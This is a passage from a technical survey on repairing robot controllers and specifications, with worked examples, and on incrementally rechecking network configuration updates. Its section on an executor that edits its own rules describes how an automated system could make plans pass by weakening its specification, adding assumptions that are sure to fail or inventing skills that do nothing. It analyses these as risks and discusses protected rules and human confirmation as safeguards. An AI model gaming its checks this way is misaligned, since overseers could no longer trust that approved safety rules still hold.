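4. If synthesis fails for any entry point, enlarge the neighbourhood and go back to step 2.
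5. Replace the old controller inside the neighbourhood with the local ones.

To meet the rejoining condition, an exit point has to be a node of the old controller, not just a cell on the map, so that the old controller resumes with the right destination.

The neighbourhood may also contain one of the robot's goals, such as the ward. A local controller that only had to reach an exit could then skip the ward, and the old controller would carry on to the pharmacy as if the robot had made its delivery. This could happen on every circuit. Livingston and colleagues prevent it with memory bits, extra variables that record whether the robot has reached each local goal since it entered the neighbourhood. The robot can leave only when all the bits are on.

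### Why the patched controller is correct

The soundness proof covers any run of the patched controller in which the environment assumptions hold. Outside the neighbourhood, every move comes from the old controller, and the rules there have not changed. Inside it, every move comes from a local controller that accounts for the new rules. The controllers join at shared nodes, so the robot never breaks ρₛ and always has a next move.

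The robot must also keep reaching its goals. Each local controller guarantees that the robot eventually leaves the neighbourhood if the assumptions hold. If the robot enters the neighbourhood only finitely many times, the old controller eventually runs without interruption and reaches every goal. If the robot keeps coming back, the memory bits ensure that it reaches the local goals on each visit, and the old controller takes it to the other goals after it leaves.

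This proof applies to a specification updated for the new map. In Guo and colleagues' patrol task, a new obstacle changes a label on the map but not the formula. A GR(1) specification usually includes the map, because ρₛ specifies which moves the walls allow, so every new obstacle produces a new formula that nobody has approved. If the robot records the obstacle in the wrong cell, the patch will be correct for an inaccurate map. An approver could solve part of this problem by separating the rules that describe the building from those that state the hospital's requirements, and allowing the robot to update only the first group.

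### When starting again is faster

The method can miss a repair when the neighbourhood is small. Suppose the blocked cell is in a passage one cell wide, and the only other way through is a parallel passage six cells away. A neighbourhood with a radius of two contains an entry on one side of the obstacle and an exit on the other, but no route between them, so local synthesis fails even though the robot could easily use the other passage. The method finds that route only after the neighbourhood has grown to include it, and each failed attempt takes time.

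Livingston and colleagues compared patching with synthesizing a whole new controller on 82 random grids of 5×10 cells. In two of the trials, patching was much slower:

| Trials | New controller | Patch | Patch time ÷ new-controller time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other 80 trials (means) | 231 s | 32.5 s | 0.411 |
| One outlier | 15.9 s | 591 s | 37 |
| The other outlier | 30.5 s | 472 s | 15 |

The ratio in the first row is the average of the ratios in the individual trials. It is much higher than 32.5 ÷ 231, or 0.14, because patching saved proportionally more time on the grids where a new controller took longest. Including the outliers raises the average ratio to 1.04, which makes patching look slightly slower than starting again. But across all 82 trials, patching took about a fifth as long in total, at roughly 3,700 seconds compared with 18,500.

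The total matters to someone running many robots, but the delay for any one robot carrying medicine must also be bounded. In the worst trial, the robot would have waited almost ten minutes for a patch, although a new controller was available in 16 seconds. One solution is to run both methods at once on separate processors and use whichever finishes first.

Livingston later explained how patching can lose so much time. His later algorithms don't first check whether the changed task is possible, because that check can take nearly as long as synthesizing a new controller. They may therefore try neighbourhoods of many sizes before finding that none works. Livingston thinks this is unavoidable unless the game has special structure that helps predict whether a patch will succeed.

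### Fixed points

The 2013 method replaces the local GR(1) problem with an easier one, which it solves by computing a fixed point, here a set of states that an operation leaves unchanged. The computer applies the operation to a set of states repeatedly until the set stops changing.

Suppose a robot has to reach a ward, and a porter can hold one door shut during each step. Room C has two doors to the ward, and room D has one. A storeroom, S, has open passages to both C and D. For any set of states X, let Pre(X) be the set of states from which the robot can move into X on its next step, whatever the porter does. The computer starts with the empty set and repeatedly applies

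Yₖ₊₁ = {ward} ∪ Pre(Yₖ).

- Y₁ contains only the ward.
- Y₂ adds C, because the porter can't shut both of its doors at once.
- Y₃ adds S, because the robot can move from there to C.
- Y₄ adds D. If its door is open, the robot can go straight into the ward, and otherwise it can go to S.
- Y₅ is the same as Y₄, so the calculation stops.

The final set contains every state from which the robot can be certain of reaching the ward. The order in which the states joined the set gives each one a rank, the largest number of steps the robot might need: 0 for the ward, 1 for C, 2 for S and 3 for D. D has the highest rank, although it is next to the ward, because the porter can keep its only door shut. Always moving to a state with a lower rank is a winning strategy.

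This is a least fixed point, written μ, because the calculation starts with nothing and adds only the states it has to. A greatest fixed point, written ν, starts with every state and removes those that fail a test, which suits tasks that never end. For example, if the robot has to keep alternating between the pharmacy and the ward, and one entrance to the ward locks behind it, the calculation removes the locked area because the robot can't get back to the pharmacy from there. It then removes any room from which the robot can be sure of reaching only that area, and continues until no more rooms fail the test.

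The μ-calculus is a logic whose formulas can nest these two kinds of fixed point. For GR(1), the set Zᵢ of states from which the robot can pursue goal gᵢ and then continue forever is

Zᵢ = νZᵢ. μY. ⋁ⱼ νX. [(gᵢ ∧ Pre(Zᵢ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬eⱼ ∧ Pre(X))].

The symbol ⋁ⱼ means the condition must hold for at least one of the environment's assumptions. After the last goal, Zᵢ₊₁ returns to the first. The brackets list three ways for the robot to succeed. It can be at goal gᵢ and able to go on to the next goal, move closer to gᵢ, or remain in states where assumption eⱼ is false. The μ on Y means the robot can move closer only finitely many times before it arrives. The ν on X lets it remain in those states forever, and the formula allows this because the environment is then breaking an assumption.

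### Patching with ranks

*Patching task-level robot controllers based on a local µ-calculus formula* (2013) applies a simpler formula to a neighbourhood of the game graph. The local controller only has to reach a set of exits, F, so the formula doesn't need the outer fixed point that makes the robot cycle through its goals:

μY. ⋁ⱼ νX. [F ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬eⱼ ∧ Pre(X))].

The paper demonstrates the method in simulation and on a physical robot doing a surveillance task. Livingston's thesis extends the method by giving each node of the controller two numbers, which record the goal the robot is pursuing and the node's rank for that goal. Synthesis computes the ranks anyway, so saving them adds little work.

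The old controller can break only if the environment gains a new move in a state the robot might visit, or if a move the controller uses is no longer allowed. Taking moves away from the environment does no harm, and neither does giving the robot more options. Added edges never invalidate a plan that is a single path, as in Guo and colleagues' method, but in a game they can if they belong to the environment, for example if the cleaner gets a key to another corridor.

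The ranks determine which exits a patch can use. Suppose the robot enters a neighbourhood at rank 9 and the patch lets it leave at rank 12. The old controller could then lead it through ranks 11 and 10 back to the same entrance, and the robot would circle forever without breaking a safety rule or reaching its goal. To prevent this, the algorithm accepts only exits ranked lower than every entry point and damaged node, so each trip through the patch brings the robot closer to its goal.

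The patch needs ranks of its own so that the next repair can use them. If the robot enters at rank 9 and leaves at rank 5, a detour with twelve ranks doesn't fit in between. Stretching the old scale solves this. Multiplying the old ranks by four, for instance, turns 5 and 9 into 20 and 36, which leaves enough room for the detour and keeps the old nodes in the same order.

Livingston proves that a controller is winning if its ranks follow a few rules. Rank 0 must mean that the robot has reached its current goal, after which it turns to the next goal it has not yet reached. Until then the rank must never rise, and it can stay the same only while some assumption about the environment remains false. The proof for a patched controller needs to cover only the patch and the transitions into and out of it, because the old ranks already satisfy the rules everywhere else. This re-verifies the whole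 strategy incrementally, but it requires the ranks to have been stored with the approved controller.

A patch can also use the doorway loophole, since the local formula still lets the robot stay where an assumption is false. A patch could therefore make the robot block a door even if the approved controller never did, and the check would accept it. To prevent this, the approver would have to add a safety rule against blocking doors.

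Livingston tested the algorithm on 139 random 32×32 grids, each with five goals and two moving obstacles. Each obstacle stayed within a 3×3 area and always eventually returned to its centre. In each trial, Livingston blocked one cell that the controller could visit and tried patches with radii from one to five cells. Patching was faster on average than synthesizing a new controller. Patching may fail at every radius in some trials, but Livingston doesn't report how often it did. The tests never blocked a goal, though the thesis includes an extension that rebuilds the controller across several goals when a change affects the states where the robot reaches them.

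Obstacles that move unpredictably make the game much larger, because every position of an obstacle combines with every position of the robot. *Moving bounding boxes and incremental synthesis for dynamic obstacles* reduces the size of the game by leaving the moving obstacle out. The method represents the obstacle as a virtual wall that appears in different places, and patches the controller whenever the wall moves, which replaces one large synthesis problem before the mission with a series of small ones during it. It also guarantees a minimum distance between the robot and the obstacle.

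### Adding a goal during the mission

A hospital might also add a second ward to the rounds while the robot is working. Livingston and Murray (2014), in *Hot-swapping robot task goals in reactive formal synthesis*, patch the controller for this kind of change. Their algorithm chooses an existing goal, ideally one near the new goal. It solves one reachability problem to get the robot from the existing goal to the new one, and another to get it from there to the next goal on the old list. The algorithm then replaces the old connection between the two existing goals with the two new ones.

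This repair is less urgent than one for a blocked cell. A robot that keeps using an outdated map could hit a wall on its next move, but no finite delay violates a requirement to visit the new ward infinitely often. The robot can therefore continue its old rounds while a computer prepares the patch.

As with blocked cells, a patch may not exist even when a new controller would work. Livingston gives the example of a robot that starts at a fork and can't return to it. On the left, it can move back and forth between s₂ and s₄, and on the right between s₃ and s₅. The original task is to keep visiting either s₃ or s₄, and the controller happens to choose the right branch. If the robot then also has to keep visiting s₂, no patch can help, because the old controller reaches its goal only at s₃, and the robot can't get from there to s₂. A new controller would go left at the fork. Livingston considers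 the example contrived and is unsure how much the problem matters for real robots. It matters most if the robot has already gone right, because by then a new controller can't help either.

Livingston and Murray found that patching compared favourably with starting again. In the thesis experiments, each robot began with one goal and received nine more in turn. Patching was faster on average, both on 43 random 32×32 grids with one or two moving obstacles and on 300 random graphs with 200 locations each. One likely reason is that a new controller has to handle the whole list of goals each time, while a patch always involves solving two reachability problems.

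Removing a goal leaves the old controller correct, because it still visits all the others. But Livingston and Murray provide an algorithm that deletes the trip to the removed goal and connects the goals before and after it. This patch always exists, since the old controller already contains a way to get from one to the other. Without pruning, the controller could grow without limit as goals are repeatedly added and removed.

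Detours around obstacles aren't pruned this way. Livingston's algorithm doesn't mark its patches, and it doesn't change the controller when an obstacle disappears, because extra options can't make a correct controller incorrect. After a long mission, the robot might still be taking detours around trolleys that staff moved days ago. Each version of its controller would satisfy the specification for its map, but anyone comparing the latest version with the approved one would struggle to tell which differences were still necessary.

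## Repairing a robot's skills or its specification

The controllers in the previous section use skills the robot already has. If no combination of those skills can do the task, someone has to change the skills or the specification. A computer can check the result in either case, but what passing the check proves depends on whether the skills or the specification changed.

Suppose the hospital robot has driven through the waste room, so it has to wash before it enters a ward. Any of these changes could still get the medicine delivered:

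- A new plan. The robot drives to the washing station and then to the ward. If the check passes, the new route obeys the approved rules on the current map.
- A new skill. The washing station is out of order, so an engineer fits a disinfectant spray and adds a skill that makes *wash* true wherever the robot is. The check passes, but the conclusion now also depends on whether the spray really cleans the wheels, which the check takes for granted.
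- A new rule. Someone deletes the washing requirement, and the robot drives straight to the ward. The check passes because the formula no longer forbids this.

These changes are easy to confuse because a single GR(1) formula can describe the walls, the effects of each skill and the hospital's rules. Software that edits the formula until the task becomes possible could be changing any of them. Some recent work avoids the confusion by editing only the controller. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), takes a trained controller that fails a safety check and adjusts it to pass.

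### Skills as formulas

In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) change the robot's skills but not the user's rules. A skill is a ready-made behaviour with a precondition (where it can start) and a postcondition (where it ends). Many planners record only these two conditions, so they can miss what happens in between. For example, a robot setting a table might carry a drink over a laptop, even though the drink starts and finishes somewhere safe.

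In their small example, a robot moves on a grid of nine squares. It must keep visiting the bottom-left and top-right corners and never enter the bottom-right corner. One skill takes it from bottom left to top right, and another brings it back. The first skill violates the safety constraint because its route runs along the bottom row and up the right-hand side, through the forbidden corner.

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit therefore run each skill several times, record the states it passes through, and write a formula for every step. One step of the outward skill is

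G((outward ∧ bottom-middle) → X bottom-right).

If a step can have several outcomes, the right-hand side lists them all, joined by "or". Under further formulas, the robot can start a skill only where its precondition holds and can't abandon it halfway.

They then divide the formulas into mutable ones, which describe the skills and which the repair may edit, and hard ones, which it must leave unchanged. The hard formulas include the user's safety rules and assumptions about the environment, as well as facts such as that the robot can't be in two squares at once.

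To find a repair, the algorithm computes the winning states, from which the robot can be certain of reaching its goal. When the goal is the top-right corner, these are the corner itself and, while the outward skill is running, the square below it. The robot starts outside this set, so the algorithm edits the skill:

1. It takes a step that leads to a winning state and lets it start somewhere else. The step into the right-middle square can now start from the centre, and the skill gains a step from bottom middle to the centre.
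2. It takes a step that leads to a losing state and redirects it. The skill could still go from bottom middle to the forbidden corner, so the algorithm removes that option.

The repaired skill goes from bottom left to top right, passing through bottom middle, the centre and right middle. The algorithm chooses at random among the permitted edits, so another run may find a different route. A user can narrow the choice by listing the state features that a repair may change.

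### Testing the new skill on a robot

The robot may be unable to perform the skill that the new formulas describe. To find out, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit train a neural network to generate trajectories that follow the new sequence of squares and stay close to the original demonstrations. They accept the skill if more than 90 percent of sampled trajectories keep to the sequence and the robot can physically follow them. Otherwise, the software forbids the steps that went wrong and looks for another repair. In the nine-squares example, two suggestions failed before a third succeeded.

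They also tried the method on Baxter, a two-armed robot that had to keep moving a block across a table without passing over a phone in the middle. One suggestion took the block behind the phone. The block could have followed that path, but the robot's arm would have hit the robot's body. The next suggestion, which took the block in front of the phone, worked.

The formulas represent the skill as always following its sequence, but it can meet the 90 percent threshold even if one trajectory in twenty strays, perhaps into the forbidden corner. Since the software generates each whole trajectory in advance, one remedy would be to check it before the robot follows it.

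### When an assumption fails during the task

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit make their repairs before the robot starts work. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, use the same technique while the robot is working. In their example, a robot has to go from an assembly area to a loading area without ever being in the same region as an obstacle. It can get there through an aisle. The obstacle is in a parallel walkway, and the specification assumes it will stay there. Before the robot leaves the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle.

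A monitor compares each transition with the assumptions and stops the robot's current skill when one of them fails. The software then relaxes the failed assumption. If the assumption was G ψ, the new one is

G(ψ ∨ t),

where t is the transition that the monitor has just observed, including the state before it, the skill in use and the state after it. The software makes the present state the new starting point and moves the interrupted goal to the front of the list. The new starting point preserves the robot's history only if some variable records it, like the contamination variable in the hospital.

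With the obstacle in the aisle, the robot has no winning strategy. The repair algorithm proposes a skill that goes through the walkway instead, a motion planner works out how to perform it, and the software synthesizes a new strategy.

Relaxing an assumption in this way requires the robot to keep its guarantees in more situations, so any strategy that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the version with the old assumption. Adding an assumption means the robot has to keep its guarantees in fewer situations. An earlier method that Meng and Kress-Gazit discuss would ask the user to assume that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would wait for it to do so. If the obstacle never moved, the robot could wait forever without violating its specification.

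The new strategy guarantees the original safety rules and goals as long as the environment keeps to the relaxed assumptions. Under these assumptions, the obstacle can make the one transition that the monitor detected but otherwise stays put. The robot therefore enters the walkway on the assumption that an obstacle that has just moved won't move again. If it does, the software can relax the assumptions again, unless the obstacle has moved into the robot's region. In that case, the robot has already violated the safety rule, and no new skill can undo the violation. Recovery also fails if the robot's low-level controller can't perform the new skill reliably.

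Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the method on a mobile robot that carries a cup to a loading table when it is empty and to an assembly table when it is full. They broke three assumptions in a single run:

| Event | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Synthesizing a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moves to where the robot was going to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup becomes empty on its way to the assembly table | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
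| A cone moves into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time, and the search for new skills caused nearly all the delay. The search is random, so its results vary. After the cup became empty, one run found two new moves where one would have been enough, and another took 38 seconds to find the single move.

### A language model proposes and a solver decides

Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, replace the random search with a language model. The model first translates the workspace and the robot's existing strategy into plain language. After an assumption fails, the system works in a loop:

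1. The language model receives the description, the task and the failed assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
2. A parser checks the format.
3. A solver adds the skills to the specification, relaxes the failed assumption and checks whether a winning strategy exists.
4. If there isn't one, the software explains why in plain language, and the model tries again, for up to five rounds.

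The explanation comes from a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to prevent the robot from meeting its specification. The software searches the counterstrategy for dead ends, where the robot has no legal move, and reports which skill broke which rule. It also looks for groups of states that the robot can enter but not leave, and reports the goals the robot can't reach from there. In one example, the software reported that a proposed skill would drive the robot into the region with the cone.

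The benchmark had 12 failed assumptions in four workspaces: the small factory from the 2024 experiment, a larger version of it, an apartment where a robot does the laundry, and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. The full system, run three times on each failure, succeeded in 35 of 36 runs, or 97 percent. Success fell to 72 percent without the explanations and to 56 percent without the plain-language descriptions.

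In the small factory, successful repairs took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the purely symbolic method of 2024. The symbolic method found no repair within the 3,000-second limit in any of the three larger workspaces. In one case, it was run without the limit and ran out of memory after more than five hours.

The difference in the small factory is weak evidence about which method is faster. The times exclude the translation into plain language, which took about 82 seconds there, although this happens only once per workspace and before anything goes wrong. Meng and colleagues also note that the language model ran on GPUs with heavily optimized software, while the symbolic method ran unoptimized code on an ordinary processor. The larger workspaces are better evidence, because the symbolic search grows so quickly with the number of variables that faster code is unlikely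 to compensate. The language model was o1-preview, from 2024, and current models would probably need fewer attempts. But a solver must still check each attempt, and in the larger factory synthesizing the original strategy alone took 90 seconds.

The language model can add skills but can't edit the rules, so a bad proposal wastes time without loosening them. It could still propose a skill that the robot can't perform, because the parser and the solver test only the skill's description. Someone would have to test the robot's ability to perform it separately, for instance with the motion planner from the 2024 system.

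Other systems divide the work similarly. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses verification results to rewrite a language model's prompts, which raised success rates on robot tasks from 60 percent to over 90 percent. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes and repairs controllers for families of environments, such as buildings with different maps. The guarantees come from a probabilistic check of each controller, so they don't depend on trusting the model's output.

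### The smallest change to a specification

If neither the robot nor its surroundings can change, only the specification can be repaired. In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014) look for the specification closest to the original that the robot can satisfy.

They represent the specification as an automaton whose transitions carry conditions, such as "in A and not in B". A revision may only delete conditions, so the states and transitions stay the same. Its distance from the original is the number of conditions it deletes.

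In one example, a robot can move only one of two objects at a time. The user wants object 2 to be in location 3 after object 1 gets there, and also wants object 1 to stay out of location 3 until object 2 is there. Both requirements can be met only if the objects arrive together, which this robot can't do. The algorithm deletes the condition that object 1 must be in location 3, so only object 2 moves. But Kim and colleagues suggest that the point of the first requirement might have been to put object 2 on top of object 1, in which case the smallest possible revision defeats the purpose of the task.

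A least-violating plan, as in the work of Ren and colleagues, breaks a rule on particular moves, whereas a revision changes the rule itself. A deleted condition therefore counts once, however many moves rely on the deletion. Suppose two routes lead to the same junction, the first requiring the deletion of conditions a and b and the second of a and c. Both require two deletions, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm would keep either one and discard the other. If the road beyond the junction requires the deletion of c and d, the first route needs four deletions in total and the second only three. An algorithm that always finds the smallest revision may therefore have to store many combinations of deletions, and Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete.

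Their approximate algorithm adapts Dijkstra's shortest-path method and keeps only one set of deletions for each state. Its answer can be arbitrarily worse than the best one on specially built graphs. They prove that it makes at most twice the minimum number of deletions on planar graphs without cycles in which all paths merge at the same node.

The approximate algorithm did much better on random graphs. Kim and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on 1,200 problems with between 9 and 529 nodes. Where both methods finished, the approximate answer was at most a third larger than the best one and usually the same size. On the 200 largest problems, the approximate algorithm took about two seconds on average. The exhaustive search failed to finish within eight hours on 63 of them and averaged 36 minutes on the rest. The solutions it found for those problems deleted at most five conditions,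 whereas the approximate algorithm sometimes deleted as many as 30, and nobody knows how close those larger revisions were to the minimum.

### Contracts and missing components

*Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a library of behaviours that engineers have already built. A mission is a contract that pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees from the robot. If no combination of library components fulfils the contract, the paper's tool can look for the missing part elsewhere or change the contract.

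Suppose a shop robot must alternate strictly between patrolling the back and the front of the shop, but the library's components only ensure that it keeps visiting both. An operation called the quotient calculates the most general specification of what is missing. The tool then finds a component in another library that enforces the order of visits. Together with the first library's components, it fulfils the original contract.

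To change the contract, the tool uses two other operations, separation and merging, which calculate the smallest change that lets the existing library fulfil it. In one example, the robot must greet a customer as soon as it detects one:

G(person → greet).

The library can only greet one step later, so the tool replaces the rule with

G(person → X greet).

Mallozzi and colleagues consider it an advantage that no designer had to look at the formulas. The one-step delay hardly matters for a greeting. But a rule that the robot must stop as soon as a person walks in front of it has exactly the same form, and the same delay there could injure someone.

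Unless the designer states a preference, the tool changes the contract if the library covers at least 80 percent of the kinds of locations, sensors and actions that the contract mentions. This test measures shared vocabulary, so it can't distinguish a rule about greeting from a rule about stopping.

An automatic repair can also change the wrong part of the specification. On a rough map of the shop, the robot can patrol the back, front and entrance in order, spending one step in each. A more detailed map divides the front into three cells, which the robot can't cross in one step. The tool can make the mission possible by dropping the required order. Mallozzi and colleagues note that a designer might instead allow more steps for the crossing, which would correct the actual mistake and keep the order.

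### An executor that edits its own rules

If the executor may weaken the rules, it can make any plan pass. In the extreme case, it replaces the specification with "true", which every plan satisfies. Kim and colleagues' theorem comes close to this case. Their algorithm provably finds a valid revision if one exists, and one nearly always exists because the algorithm may delete every condition on a transition.

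Keeping the revision small doesn't solve the problem. In an automaton for the hospital rule, a contaminated robot can stay contaminated as long as ¬ward ∧ ¬wash holds. Deleting ¬ward is a revision of distance 1, the smallest possible, but it lets the contaminated robot enter every ward, now and on all later trips.

An executor can get the same result without changing the rules. It could add an assumption that is sure to fail, so that it no longer has to keep its guarantees, or give itself a skill that makes *wash* true without cleaning anything.

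One reply is to protect a core of rules, as Pacheck and Kress-Gazit do with their hard formulas. If no repair satisfies the core, the executor has to stop and report the failure, as Meng and Kress-Gazit's system does when it finds no new skills. This answers the objection for the rules in the core, but someone has to choose them, and a protected formula is useful only as far as its terms match the real situation. Under Baxter's safety rule, the block must never enter the middle region. The rule doesn't mention the phone, so if someone moved the phone to the front of the table, the repaired skill would carry the block over it and still satisfy the rule.

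The other reply is to make a person confirm each revision. Kim and colleagues intend their revisions as feedback to the user, who can choose among several feasible plans. Mallozzi and colleagues cite a robotics method in which a person accepts or rejects each new assumption. But confirmation takes time, and the person has to understand what they are confirming. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot collects data from several places, and the algorithm took more than 15 minutes to suggest removing "g₃", one of the collection points. A user would have had little idea what accepting this suggestion meant, because the symbol appeared many times in the specification, and the researchers had to modify their translation software to find out which occurrences the suggestion referred to.

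A computer could reduce the number of such questions by checking whether the new specification implies the old one. If it does, every plan that passes the new check also passes the old one, so the rules are no weaker. Meng and Kress-Gazit's relaxed assumptions about obstacles pass this test and wouldn't need confirmation on that account. Kim and colleagues' deletions and the delayed greeting fail it, so a person would have to decide. New skills need a separate test, because the implication doesn't show whether the robot can do what their formulas describe.

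## Rechecking a computer network after each configuration change

Moving from one approved plan to another can violate safety constraints. This can happen in a computer network whenever its configuration changes. A network carries data in small units called packets, and each switch has a table of forwarding rules that determines where it sends them. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller writes these tables. It can change only one switch at a time, so for a while packets travel through a network where some switches have new tables and others still have old ones.

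McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates*, describe a tool that takes from an operator the present configuration, the target configuration and an LTL formula about the path of each packet. The tool searches for a sequence of single-switch updates during which every packet satisfies the formula. It uses an incremental model checker because it has to check a slightly different network at every step of the search.

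### Moving traffic off a core switch

In one example, packets from host H1 to host H3 pass through the switches T1, A1, C1, A3 and T3. The operator wants to take C1 down for maintenance and send the packets through C2 instead, so A1 must forward packets to C2, and C2 must forward them to A3. If A1 is updated first, packets arrive at C2 before it has a rule for them, and they are lost. In a simulated network that sent test packets continuously, updating A1 first lost every packet for an interval, while updating C2 first lost none.

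An older method, the two-phase update, avoids having to choose an order for the updates. It stamps each packet with a version number on entry, and the switches keep both sets of rules until the old packets have left. Every packet then follows either the old configuration or the new one from start to finish. Any requirement on packet paths that both configurations meet therefore also holds during the update, even if nobody specified it. But the switches need memory for both sets of rules. In the same simulation, several switches held twice as many rules as they did with an ordered update.

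An ordered update guarantees only the properties stated in the formula. Suppose the new path is T1, A2, C1, A4, T3, so both T1 and C1 must change. If T1 changes first, packets temporarily go through A2 and A3. If C1 changes first, they go through A1 and A4. Neither path belongs to the old or new configuration, but both satisfy a formula that requires only that packets arrive.

Suppose that A2 and A3 also remove malicious packets. The old path includes A3 and the new one includes A2, so both configurations are safe. An operator could easily approve them without writing down that every packet must pass through A2 or A3. The tool could then change C1 first and let unfiltered packets through. This omission would do no harm with a two-phase update.

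### Why the controller waits

Adding the filtering requirement to the formula forces T1 to change before C1, but a packet in transit during both updates could still miss both filters. T1 could send the packet to A1 just before T1's update, and the packet could reach C1 just after C1's update. C1 would then send it on to A4.

To prevent this, the controller can issue a "wait" command, which delays the next update until every packet already in the network has left. McClurg and colleagues call a sequence careful if it has a wait between each update and the next. In a careful sequence, at most one switch changes while a packet is in the network. If the packet reaches that switch after the change, its whole path fits the new configuration, because the switches it visited earlier have the same tables in both configurations. Otherwise, its whole path fits the old one. The tool therefore needs to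 check only the fixed configuration after each update, not every possible timing of packets and updates.

Waiting adds little time to an update, because a packet can cross a data centre in microseconds, while updating a switch can take seconds. The controller can pause for longer than the slowest packet could need, provided that no switch or link fails and each one handles packets within a known time. The tool also removes unnecessary waits. In the move from C1 to C2, for instance, no packet that has passed through C2 can later reach A1, so A1 can change immediately after C2. In one of the largest tests, this step removed 1,397 of 1,399 waits.

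### Labels that summarize what can happen next

The checker represents the network as a transition system. Each state gives a packet's type and location, and each transition is a hop to the next switch. A packet that has arrived or been lost stays in its last state forever.

The checker labels every state with sets of formulas. Each set, M, describes one kind of path that could start there, by listing which parts of the specification hold on that path and which do not. To decide whether M belongs in a state's label, the checker compares it with the sets M′ in the labels of the next states. M belongs if its atomic propositions match the state and at least one M′ satisfies these rules:

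- X p is in M exactly when p is in M′.
- p U q is in M exactly when q is in M, or when p is in M and p U q is in M′.

Since F p is shorthand for "true U p", it is in M exactly when p is in M or F p is in M′. The only path from a final state stays there forever, so the checker can label that state directly. It then works backward to the states where packets enter. The network passes if every set in those entry states' labels contains the whole specification.

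The move from C1 to C2 makes a small example. Leave out A3, which only passes packets along, and let t be true at T3. The specification is F t, meaning that every packet eventually reaches T3. Each state here has one possible path, so its label contains one set:

| State | Old configuration | A1 changed first | C2 changed first | C2, then A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | t, F t | t, F t | t, F t | t, F t |
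| C1 | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t |
| C2 | ¬t, ¬F t | ¬t, ¬F t | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t |
| A1 | ¬t, F t | ¬t, ¬F t | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t |
| T1 | ¬t, F t | ¬t, ¬F t | ¬t, F t | ¬t, F t |
| Labels recomputed | all five | A1, T1 | C2 | A1 |

In the old configuration, C2 has no rule for these packets, so they are lost and F t is false there. If A1 changes first, its next state becomes C2, and F t becomes false at A1 too. The checker then moves back to T1, where F t also becomes false. Packets enter at T1, so the configuration fails.

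If C2 changes first, its next state becomes T3, and F t becomes true at C2. No switch sends packets to C2 yet, so the checker has nothing else to relabel. When A1 then changes, its next state becomes C2 instead of C1. Both have the same label, so A1's label stays the same and the checker can stop without looking at T1.

Stopping there is safe because a state's label depends only on its own propositions and the labels of the states that follow it. The label summarizes the possible futures, so if an update leaves it unchanged, the earlier states keep their labels too. The rejoining condition from the hospital example applies to later steps instead, whose verdict stays the same if the automaton's state, which summarizes the past, is unchanged after a detour.

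McClurg and colleagues stop relabeling early in their worked example, but their formal procedure relabels every state from which a packet could reach the change. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of those states times 2^|φ|, where |φ| is the length of the formula. The bound for a full check uses the size of the whole model instead of the number of relabeled states.

If a switch can send a packet in more than one direction, its label may contain several sets, which the checker has to keep separate. The filtering rule forbids any single path from missing both A2 and A3. If the checker recorded only that some path from the switch misses A2 and some path misses A3, those facts wouldn't show whether the same path misses both.

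### Why forwarding loops break the method

Working backward from the final states is possible only if packets never loop. Suppose switch B1 sends packets to B2, which sends them to T3. B1 and B2 both have the label {¬t, F t}. A faulty update then makes B2 send packets back to B1.

The checker relabels B2 using B1's old label. That label contains F t, so B2's label stays the same and the checker stops, accepting a network in which packets circle between B1 and B2 forever. The F t in each label is justified only by the F t in the other. The labels would also be consistent if both contained ¬F t, which is the correct solution.

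McClurg and colleagues' tool detects and rejects configurations with forwarding loops. Network operators lose little by this, because such a loop is normally a mistake. But a patrol robot's plan loops on purpose, so the tool couldn't handle it.

In 1994, Sokolsky and Smolka published what they believed was the first incremental model checker in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus*. The checker does allow loops, and it checks formulas in a fragment of the μ-calculus, the logic of fixed points that Livingston used to patch controllers. They noticed that restarting the calculation from old values can lead to the wrong fixed point, as with B1 and B2.

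The algorithm makes a pessimistic guess and tests it. For a property such as "eventually", a new transition between two states where the property was true might have created a loop with no outside support. The algorithm sets one of the values to false, propagates the change, and then restores the value if it has support from elsewhere. For properties that use a greatest fixed point, the algorithm does the reverse and starts by assuming that the value is true.

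Ruling out loops also makes full checking easier in theory. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner show in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* that LTL model checking is PSPACE-hard only when the model has two different cycles within a group of states that can all reach one another. Otherwise, the problem is in coNP, so every failure has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Loop-free networks fall in the coNP case because their only cycles are those in which a packet stays in its final state.

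### Learning from each failure

With ten switches to update, there are 1,024 possible mixtures of old and new tables and more than 3.6 million possible orders. The tool searches by updating one switch, checking the resulting configuration and continuing if it passes. If the check fails, the tool goes back and tries another switch. It records every configuration it has visited, so it never checks the same one twice.

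The counterexample from a failed check is the path of a single packet, so it depends only on the tables of the switches along that path. When A1 changes before C2, the lost packet goes through T1, A1 and C2. T1's table is the same in both configurations, so the failure recurs whenever A1 has its new table and C2 has its old one, whatever the state of the other switches. If A1 and C2 were two of the ten switches, this counterexample would rule out 256 of the 1,024 mixtures.

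Counterexamples also restrict the order of changes. The one above means that C2 must change before A1. If a bad path uses the new tables of A and B and the old table of C, C must change before at least one of the other two. The tool passes these constraints to a solver. If the solver detects that they contradict one another, the search can stop without trying the remaining orders.

### What the tool can prove

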